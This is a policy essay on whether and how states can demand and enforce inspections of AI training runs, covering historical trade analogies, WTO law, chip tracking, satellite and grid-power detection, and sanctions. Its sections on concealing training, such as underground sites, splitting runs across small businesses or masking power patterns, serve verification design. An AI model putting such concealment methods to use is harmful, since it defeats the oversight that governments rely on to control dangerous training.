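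In its instructions for Perry's expedition, the US government conceded that a nation may decide for itself how far to deal with others, but said that the law granting this right also obliges the nation to help people shipwrecked on its coast. American officials evidently saw that a complaint about cruelty was stronger than one about closed markets, and Japan had in fact imprisoned stranded American whalers. But Perry made commercial demands alongside the humanitarian one, and a modern government could likewise attach commercial demands to a demand about AI safety.

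Wars over trade were lawful by the standards of the time. *War Manifestos* (Hathaway, Holste and colleagues, 2018) collects more than 350 documents from 1492 to 1945 in which rulers set out their legal reasons for fighting, including the protection of trade. Under the UN Charter, a state can no longer lawfully go to war merely because another has violated its rights, including a right to inspect. That would be true even if its moral claim were better than Palmerston's.

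### Whether refusal leaves a danger in place

A merchant whom China turned away was no worse off than if China had never existed, but a country that trains a dangerous AI system makes the people it threatens worse off. If the danger is real, those people can appeal to Vattel's enforceable right to security, while the merchant could only ask to trade.

The danger comes from the training run, and refusing inspection only prevents others from finding out about it. If a country with no AI chips turns inspectors away, it only deprives others of some reassurance. The difference between demanding trade and demanding inspection therefore depends on evidence that the refusing state has the means to do harm, and some reason to think it might be using them.

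The justification for demanding inspection also depends on what the training limit is for. A state whose forbidden training run would only match a model already in public use could plausibly reply that it was endangering nobody. The other states might still want to keep the rule, because one exception leads to others and training methods improve, but they would be defending their agreement rather than protecting themselves from that model.

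A loose definition of danger would erase the distinction between a demand for inspection and a demand for trade. A foreign company's better AI might put other countries' software companies out of business, as any successful competitor might. According to a note in the English edition of Vattel, a nation may reduce another's commerce by fair rivalry. If a government sends inspectors to protect its "economic security" from such competition, it is making a trade demand.

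Vitoria's exception for fear applies differently to inspection than to trade. A government may refuse inspectors because it sincerely believes they are spies, and it would have some grounds, since American intelligence exploited the UN inspections in Iraq. Such a refusal may be innocent. An innocent refusal to admit merchants costs them some business, but if a country is training a dangerous model, the danger remains however understandable its refusal of inspectors is. Outsiders should then try harder to reassure the government, perhaps by offering inspectors from neutral countries, but they have no reason to drop the request.

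### Whether inspection goes both ways

Inspection and trade can both be reciprocal, so reciprocity alone does not distinguish them. Vitoria's rule bound Spain's princes as well as native rulers, but only Spain could make use of it. In a follow-up treaty of 1843, China promised Britain any privilege it later gave another country, and got no such promise in return.

The United States and China both have large data centres, so an exchange of inspectors would expose them about equally. This differs from the opening of ports to trade in the 1840s, but the difference is smaller for most other countries. Brazil, for example, would admit foreign inspectors but seldom have its own reason to demand inspections elsewhere. The arrangement would be reciprocal in name only unless Brazilians served as inspectors and Brazil had a vote on where inspectors go.

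Exempting powerful states would defeat the claim. India has long objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons while the rest submit to full safeguards. The American and Chinese veto in the MIRI draft is open to the same objection, and so would be a clause letting each state keep inspectors out of a data centre by calling it military.

### Whether inspectors want only information

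A merchant comes for profit, while an inspector comes for information. This difference is smaller than it seems for AI, because the information may be worth more than any cargo. A leading model's weights are very expensive to produce, and a skilled inspector could remember a useful training method and take it home. A leak would also spread the capability that the inspections were meant to contain. Vattel thought a nation could keep an important manufacturing process secret and refuse to sell war materials to a state it suspected.

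These are good reasons to restrict what inspectors see, but weaker reasons to refuse inspection entirely, because inspectors mainly need to know whether the site has trained a model above the limit. They can work towards an answer from chip counts, power records and logs without copying any weights. The inspected state could also reject particular inspectors, as states can with the IAEA's. Military sites are harder to inspect without exposing secrets, because even the number of chips may be useful to an enemy. A government would have to accept some loss of secrecy there, and doing so would be reasonable only if its rivals accepted a similar loss.

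The dispute over distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, shows how safety and commercial concerns can mix. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

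Inspectors at a Chinese laboratory might ask where its training data came from. They would have a legitimate reason, since distillation (training on another model's outputs) may let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computation than a compute threshold assumes. American companies would also want to know, so the question alone can't show whether the inspection is honest. Who receives the answer matters more. The inspection serves its purpose if the answer stays with an international body that is checking the limit, but if it goes to OpenAI's lawyers, China has been forced to help a competitor. American laboratories would have to answer the same question about their own data.

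A leading state could also gain from the limit itself. The MIRI draft would leave today's models in use, including many that exceed its training limit. A company that had not built such a model before the limit took effect could not legally catch up by training one later. American companies could not pull further ahead either, but they might keep their customers for decades. Negotiators could reduce this advantage by requiring the owners of existing models to offer them abroad on fair terms. Vattel similarly thought that nations with a monopoly on necessities should sell them at a reasonable price.

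A government's claim to act for everyone also does little to show that its demand is justified. Vitoria discussed, without quite endorsing, the idea that Spain might govern the native peoples for their own welfare, as long as it was not merely for Spanish profit. In the nineteenth century the British lawyer Sir Travers Twiss praised Vitoria for defending the oppressed. *Defending Empire* points out that Twiss was also paid to defend King Leopold II's occupation of the Congo, where forced labour killed people on a vast scale. Governments that want to inspect others can earn more trust by accepting terms that burden them too, such as opening their own sites first. Their motives may still be mixed. Many writers make right intention a condition of a just war, but a government with selfish motives can make a justified request for information.

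### Whether the demand ends

Trade demands tended to grow. China opened five ports in 1842 and had to agree to open about ten more after its next war with Britain and France, while Japan went from letting foreign ships take on supplies to allowing general trade in four years. An inspection, in principle, can end once the inspector has established what a data centre did.

For AI, this is true of a single challenge inspection but not of the system as a whole. Chips that were not used for forbidden training in March could be used for it in April. Inspectors would have to keep returning for as long as the hardware existed and the limit applied, which MIRI says might be decades. Nuclear safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have gone on for more than fifty years. Whenever officials lowered the thresholds in the MIRI draft, sites that had been exempt would become subject to inspection.

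A refusing state can't count on a date when the inspectors will leave, but it can reasonably ask for conditions under which they would, such as the removal of its large chip clusters or proof by remote monitoring that nothing forbidden is running. It can also ask that the pressure end once it complies. If the demanding states answered each concession with an unrelated request, their demands would clearly resemble the trade demands of the 1840s.

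### Trade as the aim and trade as the instrument

Britain used force to obtain trade, whereas states that stop selling chips to a country until it admits inspectors are withholding trade to obtain inspection. They are relying on the same freedom to refuse trade that China and Japan claimed, which covers selling as well as buying. Vattel thought the right to refuse a sale was especially clear for goods useful in war. But he also held that when two nations are willing to trade, a third injures them by interfering. A chip-exporting state can therefore justify withholding its own chips more easily than seizing another country's chips at sea.

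States have since bound themselves by treaty to trade more freely than Vattel required. The main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A ban on chip exports to one member would normally break its rules against export bans and against treating one member worse than another. Article XXI contains an exception for security. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action

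- relates to nuclear materials;
- relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that supply a military establishment; or
- comes in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

The article separately permits action under the UN Charter to maintain peace, which would cover sanctions ordered by the Security Council. It also allows a member to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security. That provision limits only what GATT can require, so it would not excuse a breach of an AI agreement, though a state refusing inspectors might cite it.

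The United States and some other countries have long argued that each state decides for itself whether the WTO's security exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed, ruling in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that a panel can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it. It applied those tests and found for Russia. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because the global oversupply of metal that the United States cited was not an emergency in international relations. The United States appealed, but the appeals body had lacked enough members to hear cases since 2019, so the ruling never took effect.

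States that cut off chips because they had evidence of a dangerous training run would have a respectable argument under Article XXI. They would weaken it if their own ministers described the ban as a way to protect market share, which some already suspect is the purpose of American controls on chip exports to China. The best evidence of a ban's aim is what ends it. The aim was inspection if sales resume once inspectors have done their work, and trade if they resume when the target cuts its tariffs on cars.

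### Two cases

In a hypothetical case, a country outside any AI agreement has a data centre with 13,000 AI chips. The site has drawn full power for two months, and the government won't explain what it is computing. A group of chip-exporting states, which let one another's inspectors into their own data centres, asks to send two engineers for three days to read the logs of which jobs have run. The country refuses, although the group has said it will stop selling it chips if it does.

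In the first case, the engineers would use the logs only to determine whether the site was training a model far above the group's limit. The second case differs only in that they would pass the logs to the group's cloud companies, which want to win the data centre's customers.

In the first case the group has a fair complaint, because the country is leaving other people exposed to a possible danger that it could help rule out with little sacrifice. But the country has no treaty duty to admit the engineers, and the group has not shown what the chips are doing, so the refusal would justify a halt to chip sales and closer scrutiny, but not an attack. In the second case the country may refuse without giving a reason. The group has lost a commercial opportunity, and if both sides belong to the WTO, Article XXI would not excuse an export ban imposed to win it back. The data centre may be just as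 dangerous as in the first case, but the group has to ask about that danger if it is worried about it.

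## How to tell whether a state is breaking the limits

A government that suspects a forbidden training run has to find out whether the chips exist, where they are and what they are computing. Inspectors on site might answer these questions within days. Governments without access to the site can learn a fair amount about the chips, less about the building and very little about the computation. Their evidence will more often show that a state is able to cheat than that it is cheating.

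*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they tried hard. But one scheme it describes needs special hardware inside the data centres, and a state that turns inspectors away is unlikely to install it.

### Sales records

Chip sales are a good place to start, because few companies make AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following chips from the factory rather than hunting for secret data centres, partly because a developer may be able to split one training run across many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could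 trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

A record of who bought a chip doesn't show where it is now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China in breach of American export controls, about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI scaled them up on the assumption that investigators detect roughly a quarter of the trade, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, was somewhat higher.

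New chips should be easier to track under an agreement than chips that companies sold before it began, since inspectors could register each new chip at the factory.

### Satellites, heat and electricity

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest detectable size at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

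Heat images can help inspectors find a disguised data center, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that the owner might build underground or pump the heat into a lake. Heat sensing would also work poorly on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) still considers undersea sites less likely than underground or disguised ones on land, because a large training run needs constant repairs and satellites could photograph the construction.

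Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Power companies already find hidden loads of that size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each drawing an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing readings from its feeder lines with those from its customers' meters.

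The utility owned those meters, however, and Parshall assumes that investigators can trust the grid data. A state that refuses inspectors controls its own grid, so other governments would have to steal the records and could not be sure they were genuine.

Power data also doesn't establish what the chips were doing. A site with 13,000 H100s that ran at full power for two months could have performed about 3 × 10^25 training operations, thirty times the limit in the MIRI draft, or it could have spent those months answering chatbot users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tries to distinguish training from inference by how a data centre's power draw varies over time. The method needs a meter at the facility, and an operator willing to bear the cost could disguise the pattern.

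### Insiders

Even a hidden training run needs people who might talk. An engineer who worked on it could say what it was for. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs a technician to visit about once a year, so a run spread over 130 sites would keep one or two people busy with repairs alone. Electricians, internet providers and the staff of the host buildings might also notice something odd.

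Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. Money may not be enough in a country that watches its engineers closely or would punish their families, so Wasil and colleagues also propose regular interviews in person. Those require access. Without it, outsiders would depend on spies and defectors, whose accounts can be badly wrong, as some were in the mistaken case against Iraq in 2003.

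### How large a project could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other states could detect most sites down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody tried to conceal them. If a state did try, they can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The million or so chips that are unaccounted for give a very rough upper limit on what could be hidden. These estimates are not evidence that anyone has built such a site. They also leave out what intelligence agencies can do in secret, which might lower the numbers considerably.

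Parshall considers a cheat inside the United States who hides chips behind the electricity meters of larger businesses. About 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. The cheat would need one of around fifty very large industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, to conceal their power use. A foreign intelligence agency could plausibly watch that many sites, although China has far more heavy industry and so would have more of them.

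The cheat could instead split the run among small sites. Parshall estimates that some 235,000 American businesses each use enough power to hide 16 chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 such sites, and inspectors visiting businesses at random would need fewer than 3,000 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the sites within two years. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would need some 24,000 visits a year. By the same arithmetic, a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need two sites, and inspectors would need around 90,000 visits a year. For comparison, the American workplace safety regulator makes about 30,000 visits a year.

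Those numbers are based on the assumptions that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips, and that a business notices if a cluster hidden on its premises uses more than a fifth of the business's power. If small clusters could be hidden in much larger businesses, the visits needed for a 10^26 run would rise to nearly 7,000 a year.

A low limit is therefore much harder to police than a high one, even with full cooperation. For now, the runs inspectors would be most likely to miss are also the least worrying, because they would produce models no better than many already in use.

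### The time a run takes

In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40% of its rated speed. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 3 days on 10,000 chips, 29 days on 1,000 and 5 years on 16. Lower-precision arithmetic can double the speed, which would cut the time on 16 chips to about two and a half years.

Suppose a state begins forbidden training on 1,000 chips in a warehouse, and an informant reports it the same day. Intelligence officers take a week to check the story, and the agreement's council takes another week to approve an inspection. The state then has 24 hours to open the site, as in the MIRI draft, but refuses. The other governments debate for two weeks. By then 29 days have passed and the model is finished.

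This timetable is quick by historical standards. In 1993 the IAEA took about five weeks to go from demanding a special inspection of North Korea to formally finding it in breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules allow inspectors to be kept waiting at the perimeter for up to 108 hours, and a training run at the limit on 10,000 chips could end before they got in. Ten thousand chips is about 1.5% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China.

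A larger training run leaves more time to detect it. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than nine months on 10,000 chips, and finishing it in 29 days would require around 100,000. Building a site that large takes months at least, and satellites are most likely to notice it during construction. Governments would do better to respond when someone assembles a large undeclared cluster than to wait for proof of what it is computing. The MIRI draft's 16-chip limit would give them grounds to do so, but only against states that had joined the agreement.

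Other states could have the least warning of a violation at a site they already know about. If a state expelled inspectors from a monitored data centre with 100,000 chips, it could exceed the MIRI limit in about seven hours.

A fixed limit also allows more capable models each year. The MIRI draft estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 over five years. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, some sixty times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. To hold capability at its current level, officials would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the 10^22 at which the draft currently starts to require approval.

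Progress may not continue at threefold a year under an agreement that restricts research. Parshall uses a rate of 50% a year for a regime like MIRI's, which compounds to only 7.6-fold over five years. The table shows how long it would take to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today.

| H100 chips | Today | In five years, at 50% a year | In five years, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
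| 16 | 5 years | 8 months | 1 week |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 4 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9 hours | 17 minutes |

At the faster rate, sixteen chips that pose little threat today could do the job in a week, too quickly for any inspection system to respond. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the draft's restrictions on research, which a state that refused inspectors might also ignore.

### What a refusal shows

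A state's refusal to admit inspectors can be weak evidence that it is cheating, because honest states may refuse too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence so far gives a 20% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would refuse inspection 90% of the time and an honest one 40% of the time. A refusal would then raise the chance that the state is cheating from 20% to 36%.

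Suppose 20 out of 100 states are cheating, and that 18 of the cheating states and 32 of the honest ones refuse inspection. Of the 50 refusals, 18 come from cheating states, so a refusal raises the probability that a state is cheating from 20% to 36%, but the state is still more likely to be honest.

How strongly a refusal suggests that a state is breaking the limits depends mostly on how often states that obey them also refuse, and they can have good reasons to. A data centre may run military programmes alongside commercial ones. Its logs could reveal to a rival how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, or how a leading laboratory organises its work. A government may also resent inspections that stronger countries escape, or fear looking weak at home. It might want its enemies to think it has a more powerful AI system than it does.

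The states demanding access can make refusal less likely, and stronger evidence of cheating, by offering better terms. If they offered neutral inspectors and a narrow set of questions, perhaps only 10% of honest states would refuse. Then 8 honest states and 18 cheats would refuse, and a refusal would raise the probability of cheating to 69%.

Governments also should avoid counting the same evidence twice. They usually demand an inspection because a satellite image or an informant has already made them suspicious. If that evidence already raised the probability to 20%, they can't add it again after the refusal. Even a 90% chance that a state has broken the limit would not mean a 90% chance that its model is dangerous.

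### The 1963 dispute over inspections

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests. Both countries went on testing underground for more than a quarter of a century.

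*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that neither government's number came from the science. Each had made a political judgement about how much uncertainty it would accept and how much spying it would risk. American opponents of a test ban could point out that the Soviets might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but supporters could reply that it would be hard to do and would have serious consequences if discovered. Better instruments would have narrowed the disagreement, but the governments would still have had to decide what risk was acceptable.

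Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects the same quarrel over AI, and expects it to escalate. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more intrusive checks. Those checks increase the fear of espionage. Better AI could make this worse, because software that spots a forbidden run in a set of logs can also extract military and commercial secrets from them. The inspected state also has to consider what future systems might extract from the data it hands over today.

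He suggests designing monitoring to show whether a state is complying and reveal little else, with records that let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile government. He also wants the two sides' scientists to test methods together before negotiators settle their positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

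Daley's account of 1963 is persuasive, but the comparison with AI has limits. A few missed underground tests would probably not have changed the nuclear balance much, whereas one missed training run could matter enormously if the fears about superintelligence are right. Governments would then have more reason to insist on a high chance of detection. Daley mainly considers a milder agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other but still carry them out.

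The MIRI draft sets a quota of 20 challenge inspections a year. Parshall's American example has 235,000 sites, 130 of them hidden. If inspectors chose sites at random, 40 visits over two years would have about a 2% chance of finding any of the hidden ones. The quota could work only if inspectors had intelligence about where to go, or if each country's own regulators made the thousands of routine visits and other countries trusted the results.

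How much detection is enough also depends on the punishment. In a standard model that Parshall uses, a state cheats if it thinks the chance of getting caught is below

gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

A state that values a secret model at three times the expected penalty would cheat if its chance of being caught were below 75%. If other states will impose only mild penalties, they need to be nearly certain of catching it.

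### How much proof each response needs

States deciding whether to act can similarly compare the harm of acting against an innocent state with the harm of leaving a guilty one alone. If the first is half as bad as the second, acting makes sense once the probability of guilt passes about 33%. If the first is nine times as bad, the probability has to pass 90%. In the example above, a refusal that raised the probability to 36% would just justify the first kind of response but fall far short of justifying the second.

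A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone could treat the harm of inaction as almost infinite, and this method would then justify bombing on nearly any suspicion. But being certain about the stakes would not give it better evidence about a particular building, and rivals could use the same argument to justify bombing its own data centres. States would do better to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be, as Daley recommends, than to set the standard of proof during a crisis.

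An unexplained refusal to admit inspectors should be enough to justify a pause in chip sales. Exporters can resume sales once the inspectors get in, so an innocent country will have lost little.

Broader sanctions hurt more people, so the evidence required for them should depend on what they are meant to punish. If a party to an agreement has barred inspectors, the refusal is itself a breach and is easy to prove. Other states could impose sanctions for the refusal and give that as their reason. To punish secret training, they should at least be able to show that it probably happened, and a 36% probability is not enough. The same applies to a state outside the agreement, whose refusal breaks no promise and whose training may not break one either.

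Sabotage needs stronger evidence because it can destroy equipment that hospitals or banks also rely on, and a state that carries it out in secret never has to defend its evidence in public. A reasonable standard is the "clear and convincing" evidence that the tribunal required in the Trail smelter case. This might mean an informant's account that identifies the particular site and fits independent power or satellite data. Reports from two agencies that rely on the same informant would count as one source.

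An air strike may kill people and start a war, so before ordering one, a government should have close to conclusive evidence that the site is training a model far beyond the limit and that the run is unfinished. International judges have been strict about evidence offered to justify force. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the United States defended its attacks on Iranian platforms partly by arguing that Iran had laid a mine that damaged an American warship. Mines found nearby had serial numbers matching other Iranian mines. The International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and found it insufficient. Even conclusive evidence about a training run would leave other questions open, including whether the threat was imminent enough for self-defence.

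A government will rarely be able to gather evidence that strong in 29 days, let alone three. Lowering the standard of evidence for using force would save time, but it would also mean bombing more innocent countries. A better way to gain time is to ask the state to switch off the suspected site while the two sides negotiate over access, which an innocent state could easily do. At a large site, satellites could probably confirm from the cooling equipment that the chips were idle, so the state would not have to reveal its secrets. An honest government might refuse even this if the site ran essential services, but it could then offer to move them elsewhere. If a state refused every such arrangement and kept the chips running, the others would have much better grounds for suspicion than they had after its first refusal.

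## Pressure that stops short of force

A government whose inspectors are turned away has several options short of an air strike, each with different legal conditions. If it ignores those conditions, it commits a breach of its own, which makes it harder to persuade other countries to join in.

### Retorsion

Retorsion is the easiest response to justify, because the state using it breaks no obligation. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of lawyers that drafted the standard rules on state responsibility, lists embargoes as one form of it. A government doesn't have to show that the other state did anything wrong, so it can use retorsion whether or not that state has joined the inspection treaty. But it does have to check its own commitments, because the same chip embargo may be retorsion against a country outside the WTO and a breach of trade law against a member, unless the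 security exception applies.

MIRI's plan for countries that stay outside its agreement relies heavily on measures of this kind. Besides withholding chips, members would ban imports of AI services developed in those countries, so that companies could not profit by moving there to escape the limit. Members would also offer incentives to join, such as access to their computing clusters and technical help for poorer countries.

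Retorsion achieves little if the refusing state was receiving little or can get the same thing elsewhere. Some forms could even help a forbidden project. Denying visas to the state's AI engineers, for example, would keep them at home and available to work on it.

### How a chip embargo slows training

Chips are probably the most useful thing to withhold. A country with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only 29 days if it could buy another 90,000. An embargo that begins before the purchase would make this run take more than eight months longer.

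The whole project may be delayed longer, because developers also need chips to test new methods before the main run, to train the model further afterwards and to serve customers. When they can't buy more, each use takes chips from the others.

Chips also wear out, so MIRI expects outsiders' stocks to shrink. If a tenth of the 10,000 chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 5,900 would be left after five years. But if training methods improved by 50% a year, those 5,900 chips could do work that would take about 45,000 today. If methods improved threefold a year, as they have recently, the figure would be 1.4 million. An embargo therefore puts a country behind others that can still buy chips, but it doesn't stop the country's AI from improving.

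Chinese companies have also got around American export rules by renting computing power from data centres abroad that use Nvidia chips the companies could not import. The United States tried to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or owned by a parent company there. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers, because American officials fear that chips sent there will end up elsewhere.

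*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. This is one company's forecast, reported second-hand. If it is right, the rule would roughly halve the pace of a laboratory that depended on rented chips, which would give diplomats more time but would not stop the work.

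The American rule is meant to keep companies from getting round existing export controls through third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is not an attempt to get inspectors into China, and the announcement doesn't offer to restore access in return for inspections. A coalition that wanted inspections would have to make that offer and say exactly which inspections would end the embargo.

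### Why an embargo encourages home-made chips

A Chinese company that can choose freely between a Huawei chip and a better one from Nvidia will usually buy the Nvidia chip, which leaves Huawei with less money and experience to improve its own. An embargo gives Huawei customers who have no alternative. It also shows the Chinese government that foreign suppliers may cut China off, which is a reason to pay for domestic production even at a high price. In May 2024, nineteen months after the first broad American controls, China set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. It had created two such funds before the controls, so the embargo was not the only reason.

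Lifting an embargo would not necessarily reverse this, since a government that has been cut off once may expect it to happen again. Domestic chips would also be harder to verify, because foreign inspectors could not register them as they left the factory. Threatening an embargo may therefore be more useful than imposing one.

MIRI replies that the supply chain is extremely hard to copy. Besides TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, the leading chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. MIRI considers China's progress slow, and thinks that if the coalition included China, the United States and its close allies, hardly anyone outside it could make leading chips.

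That is convincing for a country such as Brazil, but less so for China, which already makes AI chips and has the money to keep trying. The United States is vulnerable in principle because it relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, but Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on it for their defence and would be unlikely to cut it off.

### Countermeasures

A government may want to go further and break a promise to the refusing state, for instance by suspending an aviation treaty or freezing its central bank's assets. Article 22 of the Commission's rules excuses the breach if it is a valid countermeasure. Articles 49 to 53 set the conditions:

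- The target must have committed a breach that injured the state responding.
- The aim must be to make the target comply or repair the damage, not to punish it, and the responding state should choose measures it can reverse.
- The measure may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or disregard the inviolability of diplomats and embassies.
- It must be proportionate to the injury.
- The responding state must first call on the target to comply, announce the measure and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent steps before giving notice, such as freezing assets that the target could quickly move.
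- It must end the measure once the target complies. It must also suspend it if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, provided the target cooperates with the court.

For AI inspections, the most important condition on countermeasures is that the target state must have breached an obligation. A party to the treaty that bars inspectors has done so. Against a state that never joined the treaty, other states can use only retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts), unless that state has broken some other duty, such as the duty to prevent serious harm abroad.

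According to the International Law Commission, an honest but mistaken belief that another state has breached its obligations does not justify measures against it. A government that froze a country's assets over secret training that never took place would itself have acted unlawfully.

Two disputes show roughly what counts as proportionate. In 1978 France would not let the American airline Pan Am switch aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast to Paris. The United States responded by ordering Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal accepted this response, although it would have cost the French more than the Americans, because an important principle of aviation policy was also at stake. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997. Hungary had unlawfully abandoned a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the Danube. The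 Court held the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

The Commission thinks a measure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same subject as the breach. Suspending a treaty on computing cooperation would therefore be easier to defend than suspending one on medicine. States also can't freely suspend their WTO commitments, because members have agreed to seek the organisation's authorisation first.

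The ban on forcible countermeasures has no exception for serious breaches. Even a state with clear proof that another has expelled inspectors and begun forbidden training can't bomb the data centre as a countermeasure. To use force lawfully, it would need authorisation from the Security Council under Article 42 of the UN Charter or a valid claim of self-defence.

### Who may take countermeasures

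Suppose China expels American inspectors from a large data centre. The United States can respond, but it is less obvious that another party to the treaty, such as Kenya, can. The Commission's rules treat some treaties as promises that each party keeps only if the others do. A party that seriously breaks such a treaty injures all the others, and each may respond in its own right. The International Law Commission (2007) gives a disarmament treaty as an example in its full commentary, and an agreement to limit AI training would work in much the same way.

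The Commission wanted to keep this category narrow, so a breach would count only if it radically changed the position of all the other parties. Expelling inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips might qualify, but making them wait a day at a small site probably would not. The other parties could also suspend the treaty itself, but they would then be freeing one another to train larger models, which they want to prevent.

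It is disputed whether states not injured in this sense may take countermeasures. A draft of the rules from 2000 would have let them in some cases. *Third-party countermeasures* recounts that a handful of influential states strongly opposed this, and that the Commission settled for Article 54, which leaves the question open. The usual objection is that powerful countries would abuse the right. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine, but governments that impose sanctions seldom explain them in legal terms. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) finds growing support for such a right but still insufficient evidence for it.

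Negotiators could avoid most of this dispute by writing into the agreement that a refusal to admit inspectors injures every party. It is unclear how much governments would use the right this would give them. Happold (2012), in *The 'Injured State' in Case of Breach of a Non-Proliferation Treaty*, concludes that the law of state responsibility has played only a small part in getting states to keep their non-proliferation commitments.

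### Security Council sanctions

Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order states to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with a country. It must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council treated the 2014 Ebola outbreak as a threat to the peace, so it could probably treat a dangerous training run as one too.

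UN Security Council orders bind every UN member and override conflicting treaties, so trade law would not block sanctions the Council ordered. The Council could also order a country to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq. This is the only measure short of force that would make refusal illegal for a country that had never joined the AI agreement.

Sanctions are hard to pass in the UN Security Council because they need nine of its fifteen votes and any of the five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China could each use a veto to protect themselves or an ally. A veto can also weaken existing sanctions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which left the sanctions in force but ended the panel's reports on breaches.

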